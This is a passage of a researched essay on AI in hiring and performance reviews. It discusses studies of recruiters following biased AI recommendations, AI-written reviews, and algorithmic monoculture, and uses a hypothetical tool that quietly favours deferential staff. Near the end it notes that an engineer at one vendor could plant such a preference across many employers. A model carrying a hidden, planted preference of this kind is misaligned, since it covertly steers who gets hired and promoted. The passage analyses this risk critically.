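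None of these experiments tests selection for loyalty or pliability, the closest analogue of the historical case. None compares an applicant who once challenged a superior with an equally qualified one who carried out that superior's plan, or makes the same comparison in performance reviews. The result of such a test is hard to predict. A model might favour the agreeable employee, or it might favour the one who challenged the boss, since career advice often praises initiative and independence. For now, the insurance company's preference for deferential writers is only a hypothetical example.

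## Do human deciders correct the AI or follow it?

A model's preference affects who gets a job only if the people using the model follow it. Many rules on AI in hiring rely on human reviewers to correct the model, but the Soviet bodies above the Secretariat also had the final say on appointments, and they probably looked closely at few cases. The evidence from hiring is mixed. People in a large experiment closely followed biased recommendations, but recruiters at a Danish job portal partly corrected a tool that recommended too few women. The recruiters could search for other candidates, while the people in the experiment had only five résumés and four minutes.

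### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through a website for paid research participants, 528 of whom gave usable data. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Two of the candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth lacked the qualifications, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The résumés signalled race through names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union. Earlier volunteers had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good.

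Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of recommendations in random order. In one set, the AI recommended a White candidate and a non-White candidate. In the severely biased set, it recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The moderately biased set either copied the preference of three real text-matching models, which had given White candidates about three quarters of the top places, or reversed it. The team dropped the trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate and some in which an error had affected the recommendations, leaving 1,526 trials.

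| AI recommendations | Chose a White majority, high-paid jobs | Chose a White majority, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, the participants showed no significant preference. With moderate bias, their choices stayed within about six points of the AI's own rates. They resisted severe bias a little more, departing from the AI in 9% to 15% of cases. Some comparisons between moderate bias and no bias fell short of statistical significance, but in all of them the participants' choices shifted toward the AI's preference.

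The 90% is the chance of choosing a White majority, so it overstates the gap between individual candidates. If 90% of participants choose two White candidates and one other, a White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and a non-White candidate 55%. That gives a *w* of about 1.7. Moderate bias gives a *w* of 1.4 and an impact ratio of 0.71. Both values of *w* are far larger than most preferences in the paired tests of current models.

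The participants also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and following a recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's recommendation. But a slight preference in the AI's recommendations matters most when candidates are similar, because it is easiest to follow then.

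A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. A common stereotype associates White candidates with high-paid jobs and the other group with low-paid jobs. Among participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it fitted this stereotype, compared with 49% when it contradicted it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily if it is obvious. These results came from an exploratory analysis, so they need a direct test.

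As a possible remedy, the team also had people take an implicit association test before the hiring task. The test measured how quickly they paired words or pictures linking race with social status. Taking it seemed to make people choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. There was also no clear sign that the effect depended on the AI's recommendation, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more independent of the AI.

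### Recruiters who could search for themselves

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, its software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for the rest. Kaya works at Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data.

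The study's measure amounts to a *w* for women: the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of available men.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top choices, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
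| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the AI's recommendations produced the most balanced lists. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists, but it is doubtful that using the AI caused the balance. Recruiters decided when to use the tool, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed. The AI's own choices were also more balanced for the jobs in which recruiters consulted it. The published averages imply that its top choices had a ratio of about 0.71 in those jobs and roughly 0.68 in the others. That gap of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 difference between recruiters who used the recommendations and those who skipped them. Recruiters may have used the tool more often for jobs that attract women.

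There is better evidence that recruiters partly corrected the imbalance in the AI's list, because this comparison uses the same jobs. The ratio was 0.66 for the full list of 100 and 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from it, so a woman on the list was about 1.2 times as likely as a man to hear from a recruiter.

The ratios are an imperfect measure of bias because they compare women and men in the whole database rather than equally qualified people for each job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired. But the more balanced lists did not seem to have a downside, since candidates on them were, if anything, slightly more likely to respond positively.

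### Why the results differ

The Danish recruiters do this work professionally, and they learn from candidates' replies how well they chose. Most of the American participants were probably not recruiters, and they had no stake in who got the job. Still, this may explain only part of the difference, because participants with more hiring experience did not follow the AI noticeably less.

The recruiters also had many more candidates to choose from. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people, whose qualifications differed. A recruiter who thought the AI had missed good candidates could look for them. The participants saw only five people and had no good reason to prefer one of the four qualified candidates to another.

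Race was obvious in the experiment, whereas Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. This may have helped recruiters judge women on their experience. It also makes it less likely that the correction was a deliberate attempt to contact more women, though a CV can still contain clues to gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI learned its preference from earlier recruiting, when names and photographs were visible.

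The recruiters could also skip the recommendations when they expected them to be poor, but the participants had to see them. An employer that requires its staff to start from the AI's ranking is closer to the experiment in this respect. Finally, the studies concern different traits, race and gender, and people may respond differently to each.

### Effort and the feeling of control

A better hiring tool can lead to worse decisions by giving recruiters less reason to check its work. Dell'Acqua describes this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking an application subtracts 0.2. If checking always reveals the right answer, a recruiter who checks can expect 0.8. Relying on a tool that is right 75% of the time gives 0.75, so the recruiter checks. If the tool is right 85% of the time, relying on it gives 0.85, so the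 recruiter stops checking and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. Real checks are less reliable than the model assumes.

Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that needed mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter received a nearly perfect tool, one that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75% of the time, or no tool. He told them how accurate their tool was and gave them feedback on a few practice cases.

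Recruiters followed the 85% accurate tool in 74% of cases and the 75% accurate tool in 53%. They spent about 19 seconds on each application with the more accurate tool, about 30 with the less accurate one, and 20 without AI. So the less accurate tool increased their effort, while the more accurate one hardly reduced it.

The differences in accuracy were small. Collins (2024) reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the better tool and 75.4% with the weaker one. The difference between the two tools was significant only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, and only barely. Dell'Acqua is a researcher at Harvard Business School, whose AI Institute calls the results clear and striking in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which is too strong a description.

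Collins also points out that the better tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own. People made the decisions worse by overruling it. So an employer that tells recruiters to overrule the AI more often may weaken a hidden preference, but it may also get worse hires. The two tools also had different descriptions as well as different accuracy figures, so the wording might have affected how much people trusted them.

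People can feel in control even when they check very little. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026, *Resume-ing Control*) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. Most said they made the decisions and the AI only did minor tasks. But one "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another said she didn't need to double-check the applicants her tool had filtered out.

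AI can also influence a decision without recommending anyone. The recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarize interviews for hiring managers, who rarely read the transcripts. One director said his team had used a scoring guide without reviewing it properly. The seventh item did not belong there, and the interviewers had asked no questions about it. If the insurance company's scoring guide contained an item such as "accepts direction readily", a conscientious interviewer would apply that preference and believe the judgment was her own.

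These interviews show how such influence can happen, but not how common it is. Surati and colleagues looked for people who already used generative AI and did not compare anyone's decisions with and without it. Some recruiters were wary of AI, and one refused to trust it with screening at all.

### Traits that recruiters do not look for

None of these studies tests whether people correct a preference for opinions, deference or another non-demographic trait. The Jobindex study comes closest, because the recruiters could not see a candidate's gender directly. But it was not designed to test hidden traits, and it did not control the tool's preference.

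Its results suggest that a recruiter can weaken a preference without knowing it exists. If the AI undervalues women with good CVs, a recruiter who reads those CVs and judges them independently will contact more women than the AI would. Recruiters could weaken a preference for deference in the same way. Suppose the insurance company's tool passes 25% of deferential writers and 20% of the others, a *w* of 1.25. If recruiters follow the tool in half of cases and pass 22.5% of each group in the rest, *w* falls to about 1.12. Over six stages, the top level would then be 66% deferential instead of 79%.

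This depends on recruiters having no preference of their own. A manager who likes deferential subordinates would strengthen the tool's effect. For other traits, people may counteract the tool. Several recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they distrust résumés that look too polished or match the advertisement too exactly, because they suspect AI wrote them. That could offset some of models' bias toward AI-written text, at least among the applicants recruiters see.

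People may also be less likely to correct an AI's preference for a hidden trait, such as deference. A recruiter may know that women or Black applicants often face discrimination and watch for it, but would have no similar reason to check whether the tool favours deferential writers. The exploratory result from the Washington experiment is consistent with this, since some people resisted only the bias that fitted a stereotype. Better checks of the tool's accuracy might not help either. If two candidates are equally good, choosing the deferential one is not a mistake, so a tool can consistently favour deferential candidates and still be as accurate as its supplier claims.

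### The limit set by the shortlist

Even careful recruiters can choose only among the candidates they see. In the Washington experiment, participants saw all five résumés, including those the AI had not recommended. At Jobindex, recruiters could search the whole database, and the group they found that way was more balanced than the group they chose from the AI's list. Neither study shows how well people correct a tool when they don't see the candidates it ranks low. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and time to read 50 is likely to see only those the tool ranks highest.

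If the AI only slightly prefers a common trait, such a list still leaves plenty of choice. When half the applicants write deferentially and *w* is 1.10, a list of 50 will contain about 26 deferential writers and 24 others. A recruiter who knew about the preference could easily choose five of each to interview, but one who did not know would see nothing odd and could not recover the good candidates who had narrowly missed the list.

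The limit is more serious for rare traits. Suppose 5% of applicants describe having challenged a superior's decision, and the tool passes them at half the rate of everyone else. A list of 50 would contain one or two such people on average, and 27% of lists would contain none, compared with 8% if the tool passed everyone at the same rate. A manager who wanted to hire such a person and found none on the list might conclude that none had applied.

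## AI in performance reviews and promotion decisions

An employee's annual reviews stay in her file and partly determine later decisions about her pay, promotion or dismissal, some of them made by people who have never met her. A slight preference in the software that writes reviews could therefore change an organization's senior staff more than the same preference in hiring, because a shortlist is used only once, while reviews are written every year and their effects add up over several promotions. Large employers already let managers draft reviews with AI. It is much less clear how often AI affects who gets promoted, and there is little evidence on which employees it would favour.

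Reviews affect people who already hold posts. A hiring tool can change the staff only as fast as posts fall vacant, but bad reviews can create vacancies. However, a manager who has worked with someone for a year can spot a false statement about her far more easily than a recruiter who has only a stranger's résumé. The employee can also usually read the review and object to it.

### From a year's work to a promotion

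Suppose Maria handles claims at the insurance company. In March she told her head of department that a new rule would make the company reject valid claims, and she turned out to be right. In December an AI system collects her closed cases, her colleagues' comments and her self-assessment, and summarizes them on one page.

The summary has to leave out most of the material, possibly including what happened in March. Her manager may not notice, since managers tend to give recent months too much weight when they review a whole year. An omission is hard to correct because everything in the summary is true.

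If the system does include the episode, the draft review could say that Maria "raised concerns about the new rule" or that she "was slow to accept the new rule". Both are accurate, but the second makes her look like a weaker candidate for promotion. The manager then edits the draft and chooses a score. Even if the software doesn't suggest a score, its text may influence the choice, because a 4 out of 5 looks odd next to a lukewarm review.

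Next, managers from several departments compare their ratings, so that a 4 means the same thing in each team. This can correct for one unusually harsh manager. If every manager used the same software, the comparison is less likely to reveal a slant in it, because the slant would be in all the files.

Two years later, a committee choosing a team leader reads a summary of Maria's last three reviews. If it considers only people who average at least 3.5, her scores of 3, 3 and 4 rule her out. A 4 in the first review would have put her on the list, but nobody on the committee knows that this score depended on how a model described a disagreement in March.

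Managers who write reviews without AI also miss some of an employee's work. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate-card company Ramp, describes the alternative to using AI as a manager with a few hours to spare who reads 2% of an employee's work and bases the review on that. Levick uses AI to summarize colleagues' feedback and submitted work, but says the opinions in the review are his own.

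### Which employers use AI for reviews

Levick spoke to Bloomberg for an article that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. The article reports that JPMorgan Chase lets supervisors write reviews with an internal chatbot but forbids them to use AI to assign scores or decide pay or promotions. According to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, the bank, which has more than 300,000 employees, tells staff that the AI's text is a "starting point" and that they are responsible for what they submit.

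Other large companies also use AI to write reviews. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Meta had announced an "AI Performance Assistant" for this purpose and that some employees were already using the company's internal chatbot to write reviews. According to an opinion piece in The Business Times, *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review*, managers at Citi draft evaluations with AI, and Disney encourages employees to prepare their own reviews with it. Boston Consulting Group says its tool has cut the time people spend writing reviews by 40%.

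These companies describe AI as a writing aid, but the payroll company Rippling sells a system, Talent Signal, that rates employees. It analyses a new employee's first 90 days of work, such as computer code or replies to customers, and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager can agree or disagree with a thumbs up or down.

JPMorgan's rule keeps AI out of the formal decision, but Maria's case shows why AI may still influence the result. The rule is also hard to enforce, since a manager can paste employees' files into a chatbot and ask who deserves promotion.

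Many US managers say they use AI in decisions about promotions and dismissals. *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, published by the résumé website Resume Builder, reports a June 2025 online survey of 1,342 US managers by the polling platform Pollfish. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it in decisions about the people who report to them. Of this smaller group, 77% used it for promotions (about 47% of all managers surveyed) and 64% for dismissals (about 39% of all). Some 21% of the group said they let AI make decisions without human input often or all the time (about 13% of all).

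These figures probably overstate how often AI decides anything. Respondents needed a degree and a household income of at least $75,000, so they don't represent all managers. A manager who asked ChatGPT how to explain a refusal could also have reported using AI to "determine" a promotion. In *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks*, the law firm Proskauer introduces the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed", but also suggests that managers may use AI for personnel decisions more than their employers realize. That would help explain why HR departments report so little use of AI in promotion.

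A survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway gave a lower estimate. One third had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but the article doesn't explain how either survey chose its respondents, so the fall may not be real. Headway also didn't ask whether the AI wrote the whole review or only corrected the grammar.

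A study for the European Commission found that a quarter of workplaces in Europe automate decisions that managers used to make, including many unrelated to reviews (Desmarais 2025, Euronews). In the OECD survey, the most common complaint among managers who use such software, raised by 28%, was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision.

Some employers, including the consulting firm KPMG and the e-commerce company Shopify, now also assess how much or how well their staff use AI. This could fill management with people who are comfortable handing work to AI, even without any hidden preference in a model. It is not steering, because the employer has chosen the criterion openly.

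### How models score performance

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on AI ratings. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the first, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500 on a scale from 1 to 5, based only on each person's name and company. It gave about 60% of them a 3, for "meets expectations", and almost never gave a 1 or 2.

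Human managers rate their staff in much the same way, avoiding the lowest scores (leniency) and bunching the rest near the middle (centrality). When told to give a 1 to the worst fifth of the executives, the model gave it to only 0.2%, or about one person instead of 100. When it rated five people at once, it spread its scores more widely but still gave a 1 to only 0.8%. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from human writing about performance, which is usually polite.

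Leniency that benefits everyone equally isn't steering, but a small preference can matter more when scores are bunched together. If a model used all five scores equally often, their standard deviation would be 1.4, and a 0.1-point lead for deferential employees would be 0.07 standard deviations. If the scores bunched so that their standard deviation was 0.5, the same lead would be 0.2 standard deviations, the size assumed in the best-known simulation of women's careers. If most candidates have the same score, a committee has to rely on the written reviews, where wording and omissions matter most.

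In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications of about 200 words at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the intended level. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together and was told to put a fifth of applications at each level, it nearly did. An employer could therefore change its staff's ratings considerably by changing how many people the software compares at once.

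In the third experiment the model had real performance data. Online workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten images on each of ten pages. The raters saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers, and had to estimate the worker's overall percentage. If *s* is the percentage correct on the page they saw, the model's ratings closely followed

rating = 20.2 + 0.525*s*

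A worker with 3 correct answers out of 10 would get a rating of about 36. That is between the worker's own 30% and the general average of 42.5%, which is sensible because a single page could be unusually hard. Human raters with the same information made errors that were about 9 points larger on average. They also gave about 10 points more for the same result when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, while the model's ratings did not change.

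An evaluator that ignores who will get the bonus is fairer in one sense, and it makes patronage harder, because a boss who relied on it could not easily reward his followers with good ratings. But managers' work is rarely as easy to measure as typing out text from images. The software would have the least objective information about the senior posts that matter most for control, so evaluating those would be more like the case of the chief executives.

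Office work probably falls in between. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared several models with human raters on 744 pieces of written work, using panels of experts as the standard. The best models' ratings correlated with the experts' at up to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the combined ratings of ordinary human raters. Newer models also showed little halo effect, the tendency to let one good or bad impression affect every other judgment, while GPT-4 showed much more. These results give employers a good reason to use AI in reviews, though an accurate rater can still slightly favor some people over others.

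### Names, wording and AI-written self-assessments

Human reviews, the baseline for comparison with AI, are also biased. HR Brew's *Race and gender stereotypes permeate in performance reviews, study finds* (2024) reports on an analysis of 23,000 reviews by Textio, which sells HR software. Textio found that managers were inconsistent about who received useful feedback, and that women were the most likely to receive low-quality feedback.

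Early chatbots seemed to repeat some of this. When Textio asked ChatGPT to rewrite feedback, ChatGPT was more likely to include criticism of someone's personality, and to remove praise, if the person had a typically female name. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another early experiment, in which recommendation letters written by models emphasized leadership less often for women. A more recent test found smaller differences. According to *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, ChatGPT's letters for male and female applicants to surgical training did not differ in length or on broad measures of language. They differed slightly in pronouns and some other types of word, but it is unclear whether this would influence readers.

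The best test of the summary step comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had models summarize both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by gender. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Both models date from 2024, and care records differ from personnel files. Still, the result shows that two models can differ greatly on the same summarizing task, and a manager who saw only one summary of each person could not tell whether the model that wrote it treated men and women differently.

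A difference in the wording of summaries matters only if it changes a decision. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) describes a way to check whether it does. Researchers remove every word that reveals the person's group from the summaries, then have a model make the decision again from the remaining text. Any gap between groups must then come from what the summaries include and how they word it.

Applicants who use a chatbot for their résumés gain an advantage with some models, and employees who use one for their self-assessments might too. Disney's staff may already be writing self-assessments with AI, and a manager's AI system might then summarize them. No one seems to have tested directly whether such a system would favour AI-written self-assessments over those people wrote themselves. The nearest evidence is from teaching, where *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that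 a model rated LLM-written feedback higher than human raters did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. If reviews work the same way, employees who use AI would have an advantage over those who write their own self-assessments, at least until most of their colleagues used it too.

### Why promotions are hard to measure

Researchers have studied AI in hiring in far more depth than AI in performance reviews. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 2,976 pairs of applications in a Japanese setting and found that they scored women 0.16 points higher than men with otherwise identical applications. The experiments on reviews mostly measure general accuracy or draw on material from care, teaching and recommendation letters, and none follows an AI-drafted review through to a promotion. Reviews are also harder to study because they are confidential, whereas researchers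 can invent realistic résumés.

An employer has its own files, but usually makes too few promotions to learn much from them. Suppose the insurance company promotes 20 of its 200 eligible employees each year, and half of the 200 are deferential. Even if the process is fair, chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.8 in almost half of all years, because 12 promotions for one group and 8 for the other already give a ratio of 0.67. With a *w* of 1.25, the company would promote about 11 deferential employees and 9 others in an average year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

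The company would need records on about 2,900 people in each group, or nearly 29 years of promotions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 1,000 job applicants a year, it could detect a *w* of 1.25 in hiring in a little over two years if it passed 25% of one group and 20% of the other. Even hiring data can be inadequate. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study in which impact ratios were too imprecise for strong conclusions, so the researchers used paired tests instead.

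Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem for promotions. Ten years of records would give the insurance company only about a 38% chance of detecting the preference, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

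## When many employers use similar models

The examples so far concern one employer with its own tool. Applicants whom the insurance company rejects can still find work elsewhere, and the outsiders it recruits later are a different mix of people from its own staff. Both safeguards weaken if other employers use the same tool or a similar one. Outside recruits, for example, would then have been selected in the same way as the company's own staff.

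Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines it as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The paper reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used HireVue's algorithms, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. These figures don't show how many hiring decisions the algorithms affected. But monoculture would make the comparison with Stalin's Secretariat a little closer, since the Secretariat served the whole party.

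Suppose someone applies to five insurers. One uses a tool that shortlists 25% of deferential writers and 20% of the others, a *w* of 1.25. The other four judge independently and shortlist 22.5% of each group. A deferential writer then has a 73% chance of reaching at least one shortlist, and anyone else has a 71% chance. If all five insurers use the same tool and it ranks the applicants identically each time, these chances fall to 25% and 20%.

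These figures exaggerate the effect on who gets a job. Five insurers with identical shortlists would lose many candidates to each other and have to go further down the list. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. Going down the list also weakens the preference. If the insurers together hired half of all applicants from one ranking, and scores followed a bell curve, about 53% of deferential writers and 47% of the others would get jobs, a *w* of 1.14. But the fixed number of jobs does not answer the claim about steering, which concerns who gets them.

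### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring

A shared algorithm can make hiring worse even if it is unbiased and more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

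Suppose two firms are hiring, and one applicant, Priya, is outstanding while the rest are ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks her top 80% of the time and bottom otherwise, and the recruiters make their mistakes independently. An algorithm ranks her bottom only 10% of the time, but when it does, every firm that uses it misses her.

| | Firm A hires Priya | Firm B hires Priya | Either firm hires her |
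|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 48% | 48% | 96% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its recruiter | 54% | 44% | 98% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

The 54% is the average of two cases. If Firm A hires first, it gets Priya 90% of the time. If it hires second, it gets her only when B's recruiter misses her and the algorithm does not, which happens 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm, because its chance rises from 48% to 54%. Firm B then gains by switching too, because its chance rises from 44% to 45%. Neither firm now wants to switch back, but both are worse off than when they both used recruiters, and Priya is more likely to get no job at either.

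Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both choose even though they would do better without it. This holds whenever two conditions are met. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person in a ranking must still be better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

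Sharing an algorithm that is better than the recruiters can do harm only if it is just somewhat better. If it missed Priya less than 4% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small. In a two-firm example, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in a three-firm example, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

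No firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm, which matters for steering. An employer that compares the algorithm with its own recruiters will find, correctly, that the algorithm gets it better hires. If the algorithm also scores deferential people slightly higher, the employer adopts that preference too.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Employers could avoid some of this by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set of questions, which 349 models answered, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often,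 and so did more accurate models from different companies. An employer that switches between the best models from several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

These results are from 2025, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 568 forecasting questions, their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data and similar post-training might explain this, though the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

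Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For two models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings typically correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. If the human rater misjudged a résumé, all the models that judged it correctly would seem to have made the same mistake.

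The team then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms choose applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms share one model, 75% get none. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but it still leaves many people with no interview, though some of them were probably unsuitable for the job.

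### Separating shared bias from agreement about quality

People whom every model rejects may be weak candidates, or they may have a trait that every model marks down. Bone and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using ten open models from ten developers, in both raw (base) and post-trained versions. They generated ten vacancies for each of 76 occupations, with two short candidate profiles per vacancy. One profile in each pair came in eight versions with the same qualifications but different names and graduation years to signal race, sex and age. Each model chose between the two candidates 20 times for each version of that profile.

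To measure shared bias, the team compared each version's callback rate with the rate for the young White man who had the same qualifications, then checked whether the differences followed the same pattern across models. To measure all other agreement, they averaged the eight versions, which removed the effects of race, sex and age, and checked whether the models favoured the same profiles. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models by 0.09 for bias and by 0.38 for everything else.

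Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came because the models agreed more about things other than race, sex and age, which employers would welcome if the agreement was about ability. But the eight demographic groups had identical qualifications, so the differences between them can only come from bias. Exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% across groups with the base models, and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. Age made the most difference. Among the post-trained models, the average rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

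The bias behind this gap was fairly small in the average model. Callbacks to older applicants fell by 3.6 points after post-training, on top of an existing gap of 2.1 points. If about half of all candidates get a callback, the combined gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet older candidates were 1.4 times as likely as younger ones to be rejected by nearly all the models. An auditor who tested one typical model would see the callback gap but not this larger difference.

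It is less certain that the rest of the agreement reflects merit. If all ten models shared a preference for certain universities, or for a certain way of listing skills, that preference would also raise the correlation that remains after averaging out race, sex and age, and it would be easy to mistake for skill at choosing candidates. The team's measures of how well a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' decisions, up from 9.3% for the base models, but left most of it unexplained.

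The 17.3% figure also depends heavily on how the test was designed. Each candidate had only one rival, so if the models had agreed perfectly, about half the candidates would have counted as excluded. When the models rated candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were below 1% for the base models and between 47% and 55% for the post-trained ones. Older candidates did worse in both tests, which makes that finding more reliable than the overall rate.

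The experiment also differed from real hiring. Bone and colleagues used only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and gave them all the same short instructions. The profiles listed only a job title, a degree, a university and a few skills. Real decisions could vary more because vendors have their own software and prompts and employers have their own settings. Karvonen and Marks found that a model's race gap changed with the description of the company. Real decisions could also be more alike if a vendor gave all its customers the same prompt.

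### Evidence from a vendor's records

The best evidence from tools in use comes from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics' models were not LLMs. The company trained them separately for its clients, using game results from at least 50 of a client's current employees in the role.

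Despite this tailoring, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 42%, so if the decisions were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. Chance alone would produce more repeated rejections among people who applied for unusually selective jobs, but the team allowed for differences between positions and still found more than chance would explain. One reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could affect several applications.

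Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made the applications about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately.

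Complete exclusion was rare. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant would have passed 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. When the team simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent. Also, a model's recommendation only means that a recruiter will consider the applicant.

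Preferences shared by competing developers' models are probably accidental, but an engineer at a single vendor with 156 clients could plant one that affects hiring at all 156.

### Whether competition would correct the bias

An economist might object that biased hiring puts a firm at a disadvantage. If most insurers reject good candidates for writing bluntly, another insurer can hire them and do better than its rivals. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a version of this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. A firm gains by finding information the shared algorithm lacks, for example through its own personality test, so a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave rivals little to gain.

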